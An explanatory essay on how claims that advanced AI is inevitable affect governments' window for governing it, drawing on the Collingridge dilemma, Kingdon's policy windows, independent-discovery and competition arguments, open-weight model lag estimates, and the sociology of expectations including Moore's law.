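# How claims of technological inevitability shape the governance window for advanced AI

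## What an inevitability claim says and what a governance window is

An *inevitability claim* holds that a technology will be developed, or come into general use, whatever governments, firms or the public choose. Company heads, investors and politicians often make this claim about more advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People made such claims about other technologies long before they made them about AI. MIT Technology Review's essay *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) quoted the economist Lester Thurow, who called technological change a "tectonic force" that people must obey and cannot master.

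Inevitability claims matter for law because a government that accepts one has little reason to ask what it could still change. A government's *governance window* is the period in which it can still change how a technology develops without sacrificing more than it is willing to. Talk of inevitability may shorten that period, and published evidence of a technology's limits may lengthen it. Both possibilities can be tested only if the terms are defined precisely.

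### Five claims inside "AI is inevitable"

The sentence "AI is inevitable" runs together at least five claims:

1. Someone could build it.
2. Someone will build it.
3. It will arrive on a given schedule.
4. People will adopt it widely.
5. Rules cannot alter its course.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, engineers might know how to build a machine that cuts hair at home, but companies might never think it worth making. A company might make one, but fifteen years later than it told its investors. The machine might come out on time but go unsold because people prefer their barbers. And even if it sold by the million, a safety regulator could still decide how fast the blades turn and whether children may use it.

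A technology can be widely adopted even though its design was not inevitable and governments can still change it. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas. According to MIT Technology Review, they run on electric motors because the electric power industry swayed consumers' choices decades ago. Governments changed cars after they had been widely adopted. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the cleanup came after millions of dirty cars were already in use.

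Inevitability claims about AI usually concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time span predictions should cover, and what path technology takes in the long run. They credit the first published claim of inevitability to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared that a "singularity", a point past which accelerating technology changes human life beyond recognition, was inevitable, though he said nobody could yet predict the technical process leading there. Ten years later he also argued that the prize for being first would be so large that people would do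 anything to win it. Evidence about computers does little to test that argument, because it is about how people behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, writing in 2009 that the forecast depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considered likely but not guaranteed.

A prediction can get the date wrong without showing that the technology is impossible. Fisher and Severini also recall the American historian Henry Adams, who used the growth of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That did not happen, but his error has no bearing on whether machines can think.

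Speakers tend to offer evidence for the first claim and draw conclusions about the fifth. For example, a striking laboratory result is good evidence that a machine is possible but almost no evidence about whether a licensing law would work.

### Technological determinism as description and as excuse

Many inevitability claims rest on *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval (the field behind search engines), describes that logic as one of efficiency and finds that this view is dominant in computing.

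History gives poor support to the idea that technologies are adopted because they are the most efficient. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) retells how Cyrus McCormick installed pneumatic molding machines in his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s, at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process, and at a higher cost. McCormick wanted them because unskilled men could run them, which let him get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. Early bicycle makers also disagreed about wheel sizes and where the rider should sit. *We Need an Interventionist Mindset* (boyd, 2025) cites the historical finding that today's standard design won through a struggle between competing groups, not because it was the best in the abstract.

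The correction can go too far. Winner warned that people who explain everything by social interests end up implying that the machines themselves make no difference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that determinism, as a way of building scenarios, keeps hard constraints in view, such as the energy that AI systems need. The drawback, according to the paper, is that it loses sight of the people and institutions who steer development.

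In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), the sociologist Sally Wyatt distinguished between different uses of technological determinism. *Descriptive* determinism is an account of how technology develops, which historians can test. *Justificatory* determinism is a reason for not interfering, on the grounds that the technology is coming anyway, so nobody is answerable for it and trying to stop it is a waste of effort. MIT Technology Review found a clear example of the justificatory kind in a *Forbes* report on electronic tracking. The reporter feared that the new systems might make everyone a slave of the state, but concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that Senator Richard Blumenthal used inevitability in the US Senate's hearings on AI to argue that a pause could not work.

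A person can accept technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, and still want to intervene. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders presented AI as a force acting on American workers from outside. Sanders nevertheless demanded a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy. These remedies mostly adapt society to AI and accept the technology as it comes, so determinism may have limited which remedies he considered. Zachary's larger complaint is that nearly every influential American who talks about AI speaks in determinist terms, though scholars gave determinism up long ago.

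### Early choices and the Collingridge dilemma

Winner also wrote in his essay that people have by far the most choice over a technology when they first introduce it. As equipment, investment and social habit build up around it, their early freedom "vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made".

Winner separated the decision to have a technology at all from decisions about its design. His example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s on. At more than $50,000 apiece, it suited only very large farms, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Adding electronic sorters later changed the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming again, so the decision to have the harvester had not fixed all its effects. Winner thought that certain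 other technologies left no such room for design to matter. He argued that an atomic bomb requires a rigid chain of command however engineers design it, so the only decision that counts is whether to have one.

Even if choice is widest at the start, it is hard to choose well then, as the British historian of science David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but slow and expensive to change once they are known, because other technologies have come to depend on it. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. Collingridge's own summary, reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful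 Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He used the car as an example. In 1908 makers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but none of them could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were known, changing the car had become very difficult.

Collingridge thought societies could still control technology, and he advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also advised keeping several technical options alive, and that a system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few enormous units. Croy objected that the ability to correct a technology costs money, so someone must decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee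 smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it. Croy's solution was to argue that people are never simply ignorant or simply too late, and that most technologies fall somewhere in between, where forecasts are partly reliable.

The record since 1980 supports Croy, at least for pollution and industrial safety. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Regulators have done well when a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, because chemists understand what a given pollutant does whichever engine emits it. They have also done well with civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations run the systems and engineers build in several layers of protection. They have had much more trouble with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks diffuse in this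 way, since people apply it to almost anything they can put into words, so Collingridge's original pessimism may fit it better than it fitted power stations. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, writes that governments risk harm to citizens if they regulate AI too little, and risk limiting innovation or driving it abroad if they regulate too much.

### The policy window and the structural window

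Debates about AI law use the word "window" for two different things.

One of them is political. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run independently through a political system. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, the strongest of which, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), are technically viable and easy to put into practice. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A *policy window* opens when the three streams meet and political attention makes a new rule possible for a short time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe this opportunity as often fleeting. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, therefore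 passes on the advice to have a proposal ready before the window opens. If no bill is ready when a scandal breaks, attention can easily move on before a law is passed.

The other is the *structural window*, the part of the governance window that depends on physical, technical and economic facts, such as how widely advanced chips have spread. It is Winner's early freedom from a government's point of view. News coverage has no direct effect on it. It closes as factories go up and customers build their work around a product. For AI, it also closes as copies of a model spread.

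The structural window or the policy window can be open while the other is shut. In 1908 the structural window for the car was wide open, but there was no policy window on smog because no official had a problem to point to. The tomato harvester shows something close to the reverse. By the time Winner wrote, a legal-aid group had sued the University of California over its research on such machines, but most of the growers had already left the business. A ruling could steer later research but could not easily bring the growers back.

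AI can produce a sharper mismatch. Suppose a company publishes an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A year later, criminals use it in an attack that dominates the news. Legislators now have a problem to address, public support and possibly a draft law, but copies of the model sit on private computers in dozens of countries and no law can recall them. The structural window has closed for that model. It may still be open for the next one if building it takes chips that few firms own. Much of the argument over whether to regulate early or wait is about which facts become hard to change, and how fast.

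### Documented capability limits

A *documented capability limit* is a published finding that a technology cannot do what its makers promised with the accuracy, at the cost or by the date they promised. A sceptic's opinion does not qualify, however well founded, because the definition requires a promise and a result to compare with it. For example, if a firm sells police forces a system that it says identifies suspects correctly 99 times in 100, and an independent laboratory publishes a test in which the system is correct 80 times in 100, that result is a documented capability limit.

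A test showing that a system does not work could widen the policy window by giving legislators a specific problem to point to and weakening the claim that everyone will soon depend on the system. But it could also narrow the window if legislators decide that a product that does not work needs no law and move on to other issues.

The structural window could also move either way. Police forces may delay buying and investors may hold back, so that less equipment and fewer habits build up around the system and a later government can change it more easily. Or the firm may treat the test as a list of repairs and raise more money to make them, especially if its promise has become a target it must meet, which scholars call the promise–requirement cycle. Time could also be lost less visibly if police forces keep buying a flawed system because it is cheap, while legislators who have read about its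 failures assume that the market will deal with it.

How much a limit proves depends on which of the five claims it concerns. A missed date is evidence against the predicted schedule but not against the other four claims. Poor accuracy is a reason to expect slower adoption, at least among buyers who care about accuracy. Refuting the first claim would require showing that no design could ever do the job, which a test of one product on one day cannot do. AI developers replace their models within months, so a test result can be out of date before a legislature has finished debating it.

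## The case that advanced AI will be built whatever governments do

Some people argue that someone will build advanced AI whatever governments decide, and their argument is a serious one. Inventors who have never met often come up with the same useful inventions at about the same time, so no single country or company is indispensable. Anyone who turns down a powerful technology loses ground to rivals who use it. Knowledge of how to build the technology leaks out, and eventually finished copies do too. They conclude that a government that restrains its own laboratories changes only who builds advanced AI first.

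This argument is about how people act when they have rivals. It does not depend on technology having a logic of its own, so most of the historians' objections to technological determinism do not apply to it.

### Independent discovery

In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ten years later Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. According to Allport's summary in *Social Change* (1924), Ogburn argued that a culture makes inventions possible, and even inevitable, by supplying the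 materials and ideas that inventors combine.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. He thought that many discoveries credited to one person had been close to being made by others, who dropped the work when they saw the result in print. If Merton was right, losing any one inventor or laboratory would usually delay a discovery only briefly.

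The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who runs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has applied similar reasoning to AI. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the main ideas for training neural networks had little effect until computing got cheap, long after they were first proposed. Once computing is very cheap, he argued, any doctoral student can run the experiments, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come much later. Dafoe's argument goes further than Ogburn's because it limits the date as well as the outcome.

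The list of 148 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ogburn and Thomas could list only inventions that somebody had made, not useful machines that nobody thought of or that everyone gave up on, so the list can't show what share of possible inventions people eventually find. The inventors were also independent only in the sense that they did not copy each other. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, and both hoped to profit under the same patent law, so a government could have affected them both by changing it. AI laboratories have even more in common, since they compete for the same kinds of chips and many of the same researchers.

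In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy weighs the evidence on *path dependence*, the extent to which a technology's starting point determines where it ends up. He borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Clancy's case for strong path dependence is that new technologies are largely combinations of older ones, and inventors explore the enormous number of possible combinations haphazardly. A few options then get an early lead, often by luck, and that lead helps them get further ahead. The case against is that the useful combinations may be few, people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and human inventors can look ahead, which evolution cannot do.

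Clancy concluded that path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. He expects policy to greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but thinks the major ones will eventually be developed in some form. Dafoe gives more weight to the limits, and told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate path dependence because some technologies were much more practical than their rivals. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a middle position, that early investment might have produced practical electric cars five or ten years sooner.

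Nick Bostrom's 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity* gives the most careful version of the claim that technologies will be built eventually. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. A collapse of civilisation or a lasting worldwide decision to stop development would violate that condition. The conjecture sets no date, and Bostrom allowed that funding decisions could speed up or delay particular capabilities, so a government could accept it and still delay a technology by thirty years.

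Dafoe would reply that delay gets harder to sustain as computing gets cheaper. That is probably true up to a point. But AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a slowdown in AI would probably also slow the fall in computing costs.

Even by Dafoe's estimates, individual choices can move the schedule enough to matter to a legislature. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developed by researchers worried about AI safety that trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Dafoe suggested that without any investment in safety, the market might have solved the problem about two years later. That delay is very short relative to the history of civilisation, but it is as long as a full term in the US House of Representatives.

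### Competition between rivals

Vernor Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that if the singularity he predicted can happen, it will. He thought work toward it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

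Vinge expected safety rules built into machines to fail for the same reason. He argued that any rules strict enough to control a machine would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He also saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain, so closing one route would leave the others open.

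Historians of technology like to say that a new technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". On his account, most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others eventually have to adopt it too, or they lose their resources to that group. This can happen without frequent wars, because people see the threat coming and adjust in advance. He thinks this explains why scholars who study a single invention closely find many choices, while those who study whole centuries find patterns that nobody chose.

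Dafoe's main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese lost the technology and went without it for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a government determined to learn everything it could from the West.

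The example is more useful to a historian than to a legislator, because Japan's restraint lasted two centuries. That is only a delay on the scale of world history, but for the shogunate it was about eight generations of success. Wiblin pointed out that the sea gave Japan this freedom, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt competitive pressure much sooner. The strength of that pressure therefore depends on circumstances. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but added that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politicians.

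Governments also write many of the rules under which companies compete. A company that pays for an expensive safety test on its own may lose customers to one that skips it. If the law requires both companies to run the test, neither loses customers to the other for running it. Regulators routinely impose such requirements within one country. Doing the same between countries takes an agreement that each side can check, which is much harder.

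Vinge's claim that all governments acting together would fail is far bolder than the claim that one would fail alone, and he supported it only by pointing to how much there was to gain. If every government enforced a ban, the "someone else" who got there first would have to hide the work from all of them. That would be difficult at present, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Hiding the work would get easier if the cost of training fell far enough.

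Dafoe seems to accept that coordination would change the outcome. He told 80,000 Hours that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for AI to go well, since a coordinated world could limit its use of AI to what was safe. If so, competition compels AI development only while the competitors fail to agree.

He also disagrees with Vinge about how competition affects safety. He said developers make safety a high priority because a model that does not behave as its users intend is a bad product. This is true of faults that customers notice. A customer will drop a model that keeps deleting files, but has less reason to drop one that might help a stranger make a weapon. Competition will probably lead developers to fix the first kind of fault and neglect the second, where Vinge's worry still applies.

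Defenders of the inevitability argument can reply that the world has no agreement between great powers, that suspicion alone is enough to keep a race going, and that a country might sign an agreement and then cheat. This is a good argument against one country stopping by itself, but it does not show that an agreement with inspections would fail.

### How quickly models spread

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), according to the Axios article *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights eleven days after the release.

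David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, used the release to argue against regulation, complaining about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," he wrote, if America bogged itself down. Five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block *frontier models*, the most capable general models of the day, if they failed independent safety tests. Axios noted that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases. Sacks was making the narrower inevitability argument, that Americans cannot stop AI alone and would lose their lead by trying.

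Closed models' lead over open-weight models depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it on a broad index of AI performance, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but on this index it was 95 days behind at launch.

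Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model when Raschka made his comparison on December 3, 2026. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4.

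Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are. According to *What comes next with open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, open models have always been six to eighteen months behind.

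The gap between open models and the frontier is not closing on any reliable schedule either. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the trend on one index to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

The argument that restraint is futile is about as strong whether open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months or ten. Many laws take longer than ten months to pass, so an open-weight model may match today's best closed one before a new law applies. This short lag is strong evidence that a rule covering only a few closed models will not keep their abilities scarce for long, but weaker evidence that nobody can slow the development of the most advanced models.

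A model's weights spread only after a company decides to publish them. Moonshot chose when to release Kimi K3, and the Chinese government could have told it not to. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. The fast spread of open-weight models is therefore partly the result of government decisions. Those who think the spread is inevitable can reply that one company's caution does not bind the others, and that a single release is enough to make a model widely available. That is true of any given model, but it does not settle what the few companies able to build the next one may do with it.

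A fast follower may also depend on the leader. It can see which methods worked and avoid the expensive failures. It may also train its model on the leading model's answers, which engineers call *distillation*. If the American laboratories stopped for a year and Moonshot progressed independently, it would catch up after about three months and finish the year about nine months ahead. If it relied mainly on copying, it would come close to the American level and then slow sharply. Raschka's figure would be 93 days in either case, because he measured it while the leaders were still advancing.

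The evidence is mixed on which of these is closer to the truth. Interconnects finds it remarkable that open laboratories have kept the gap so stable on far smaller budgets. They may be saving money by using methods that others have already worked out, or they may just be good at their work. The newsletter's later piece, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), argues that their long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue brings more investment. Defenders of the inevitability argument can fairly say that laboratories that rely on others' work now need not always do so. Chinese laboratories have able researchers of their own, and they will still know which methods work even if they can no longer follow others.

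The lag also gives a rough idea of how much different rules would shorten the American lead. If American regulators held every new model for 30 days before release, the laboratories could keep working during the wait, so the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The public frontier would run 30 days late, and a lead of 93 days would shrink to about 63. It would shrink further if the laboratories lost revenue or useful customer feedback during the wait. A halt in training new models could shorten the lead by a day for each day it lasted. Sacks complained about release approvals and data-centre bans together, but a ban on data centres is much closer to a halt in training, because it limits the computing power available for every later model.

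Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The true lead could therefore be longer than 93 days, or shorter if Chinese companies are holding back more than American ones.

### Certain or only probable

How much this argument should affect policy depends on how certain its conclusion is. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and distinguish strong ones, who think the change is certain, from weak ones, who think it is probable. They put Bostrom in the weak group and Vinge in the strong one, along with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable".

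In his 1993 paper, Vinge admitted that the singularity might not happen at all, because computer hardware might stop improving or the philosophers who doubted that machines could think might be right. He was certain only that if people could build such a machine, somebody would. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Fisher and Severini object that the strong position requires certainty at every step. To illustrate, suppose someone is 90% sure of each of four claims: the machine is possible, several groups can find it, competition will drive them on, and the knowledge will spread. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A believer can answer that they are not independent, because each new competitor makes discovery more likely and the spread of knowledge creates new competitors. That is a fair answer, and it raises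 the figure, but not above 90%, because all four claims together can't be more likely than any one of them.

A government that thought advanced AI was 80% likely would have good reason to prepare for it, and also to try to influence whether it is built, when it arrives and who controls it. Even Vinge thought people could affect how the singularity went. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that people still had the freedom to "establish initial conditions".

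Competition is the premise people can influence most, because whether rivals race depends partly on what they believe about each other. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

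## The case that promises about the future help to bring it about

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton explained how a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Depositors who hear that the bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails because they did. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions about AI might work the same way. Investors who believe that more advanced AI is coming pay for the data centres it needs, and graduates who share that belief go to work on developing it. If enough people act on the belief, more advanced AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

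Scholars call a belief of this kind a *performative expectation*, because it changes what people do now and so affects whether it comes true. The *sociology of expectations*, a branch of science and technology studies, examines such beliefs. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) described their approach as looking at the future rather than into it. In their own case, the transplanting of animal organs into people, this means asking who is predicting such transplants now and what money and permissions the predictions bring them, rather than whether the transplants will ever become routine.

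According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) presents the theory that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the sociology of expectations, a "promise" is usually a picture of what a technology could do, and the people who spread it need not have committed themselves to anything. This differs from ordinary English, in which, as Nerlich (2017) explains in *Promises, promises, promises*, people who promise something oblige themselves to do it. Nerlich describes a Twitter exchange in which science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe said that geoengineering researcher David Keith had promised that geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy. Keith answered that he was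 not sure what kind of promise he was supposed to be making.

Promises can still create obligations. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people convert promises into requirements, a process called the *promise–requirement cycle*. A good example is the arrival of American hybrid maize on French farms after the Second World War, which Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*.

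The cycle begins with a broad promise, which gives many people a reason to listen. In 1949 Louis Bidau, who led the French maize growers' association, told a congress in Pau that hybrids were the best way to improve a crop that small farms depended on and that helped the national economy. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, adds that promoters almost have to exaggerate, because a modest forecast would not win them enough allies or money.

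If the promise persuades funders, they give the project a *protected space*, meaning time and money to experiment without having to show an early profit. For example, the Marshall Plan paid for French imports of American seed, the agriculture ministry supported a national system for producing hybrid seed, and the state's agronomy institute bred varieties suited to French soils and weather.

Someone also has to turn the promise into numbers. The French government planned to raise the area under maize from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and the yield from 15 to 20 quintals per hectare (a quintal is 100 kilograms). Once officials had set the target of 20, the ordinary yield of 15 became a shortfall that somebody had to explain.

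Rivals then join because they fear being left out. France itself had joined this way. Its experts thought French farming lagged badly, and several visited the United States to find technologies worth copying. Van Lente's thesis includes a larger case, the worldwide race for high-definition television.

These steps often overlap, since many funders want a specification before they pay. The steps also repeat, and Borup and Konrad (2004) write in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* that the gap between what promoters promised and what engineers can do may shrink with each round, though not always.

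Promises also help strangers coordinate. A merchant will stock hybrid seed if he expects farmers to plant it, and farmers will plan to plant it if they expect merchants to stock it. In Joly and Le Renard's summary, van Lente held that promises reduce this uncertainty by giving everyone the same picture of who will do what. Van Lente and Arie Rip's *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998) traces this effect through a whole field, where a label that researchers used to win support for work on industrial filters grew into a recognised branch of engineering.

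But a promise can be too broad to help, and the cycle can then stall before anyone writes a specification. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* (Parandian, Rip and te Kulve, 2012) examines organic electronics and nanotechnology for drug delivery. In both fields, open-ended promises appealed to policymakers, but firms were reluctant to invest in specific products because nobody had said what customers would want, so each firm waited for the others.

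### How promoters make a technology look necessary

Many technologies attract promises, but few come to look unavoidable. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* explains how promoters make a technology look that way. They start with a problem and present the technology as the solution that everyone will have to adopt. In the 1980s, promoters of genetically modified crops offered them as the cure for world hunger, and molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Later promoters offered the same crops as an answer to global warming. Reusing the same solution for a different problem suggests that promoters had chosen the solution first.

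Promoters then add urgency, often by appealing to competition. They say that the winners will take everything and that a country that waits will find no place left. Joly notes that this argument is common in Europe, where its supporters warn that dropping out of the race will leave Europe unable to afford its social model. Promoters also appeal to morality. In 2004 the US under secretary of commerce for technology listed hunger, blindness, pollution and disease among the problems nanotechnology might remedy, and concluded that trying to halt it would be unethical. In both appeals, promoters take for granted that the technology will work as promised.

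Promoters also need people to believe them. Joly finds that they often present technical progress as if it followed laws of nature. One example Joly gives is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. The word "law" suggests that the trend is inescapable, even though people produce it.

Promoters find it hard to present a technology as both new and reliable. Joly describes promoters who tell investors and patent offices that their technology is revolutionary, then tell worried citizens that it is nothing unusual because farmers have always modified plants. People who hear both stories may stop trusting either.

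By this stage, competing options have begun to disappear. In Joly's account, people start with several options, settle on one promise, turn it into requirements and end up seeing it as a necessity. Options without early support die out. Joly uses the economist Brian Arthur's work to explain why that support matters so much. As more people use a technology, it gets cheaper to make, its users learn to get more out of it, compatible products appear, and each new user makes it more useful to the rest. Joly's example is agricultural research, where he says work on genetically modified crops has shut out ecological farming methods.

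In hindsight, the surviving technology seems inevitable because nobody can see what the others would have become. This lack of evidence also weakens the theory, as Joly more or less admits, because nobody can prove or rule out that ecological methods would have done better. Societies also cannot fund every option forever, so the fact that a choice was made early does not in itself show that it was a bad one.

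### How Moore's law became a schedule

Moore's law began with a 1965 article in *Electronics*, which had asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the chip industry. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that he mainly wanted to tell readers that integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, would make electronics much cheaper. At the time, integrated circuits cost considerably more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and their main customer was the military.

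Moore plotted a handful of points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about sixty components in Fairchild's laboratory. The number of components had doubled roughly every year. He extended the line for another decade and predicted about 60,000 components in 1975, a thousandfold increase. He did not expect to be precise, but the industry stayed close to his line.

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, worked out that the growth had come from larger chips, smaller components and designs that wasted less space. He thought designers would soon have no more wasted space to remove, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts as closely as possible. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling of components every two years, but not until about 1980, because Intel had several larger charge-coupled memories on the way. However, radiation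 from their own packaging wiped out the data stored in these memories. Intel never introduced a second one, and the slowdown Moore had predicted for 1980 came at once.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, concludes that Moore's law is a series of laws that replaced each other as the industry changed. The 1965 version was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. By the early 1980s people treated it as a rule about the density of memory chips, and a popular version says that performance doubles every eighteen months. If people revise a law whenever the facts change, it will look more accurate than any single version was.

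Chipmakers also began to treat Moore's law as a goal. Moore says that they did not analyse their pace at first, but deliberately tried to keep it going once they noticed the pattern. The Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap later made the goal formal, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. The makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery can use a roadmap like this to learn what they need to have ready and when. A chip company cannot move to a new generation until all its suppliers have.

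According to Moore, once companies recognised that a new generation was coming every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of each other. Falling behind was expensive. Moore estimated that finished silicon sold for about a billion dollars an acre, so a company that fitted fewer transistors on each acre was wasting expensive silicon.

The move from three years to two is the best evidence in this case that a prediction can speed up a technology. The companies had learned about the trend, and the physics of silicon had not changed. But the evidence is only one participant's account, and growing demand or better equipment may have contributed. Moore himself came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's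 Law* goes further, arguing that nothing about the law was inevitable and crediting hard work, ingenuity and market incentives.

### AI's promises and spending commitments

Promises about AGI are harder to check than Moore's law, which anyone could test by counting transistors. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) introduced the term *deep hype* for long-running, exaggerated promises to transform civilisation, set in a future so distant and undefined that people can hardly verify them now. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but deep hype can attract money for longer because there is no date on which the promise has clearly failed.

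The paper shows that the predicted dates vary. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

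These predictions only partly fit the definition of deep hype, because they give specific dates, 2028 and 2030. A bigger obstacle to checking them is disagreement about what would count as AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft chose a financial test, under which AGI arrives when it generates at least $100 billion in profits. If those reports are right, the companies turned a vague promise into a specification, much as French officials did with maize.

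The paper also treats AGI as a fiction that gains credibility from real AI products. This is its weakest point, because those products have improved quickly since the paper came out, and a promise can turn out to be largely right even if it is vague and self-interested.

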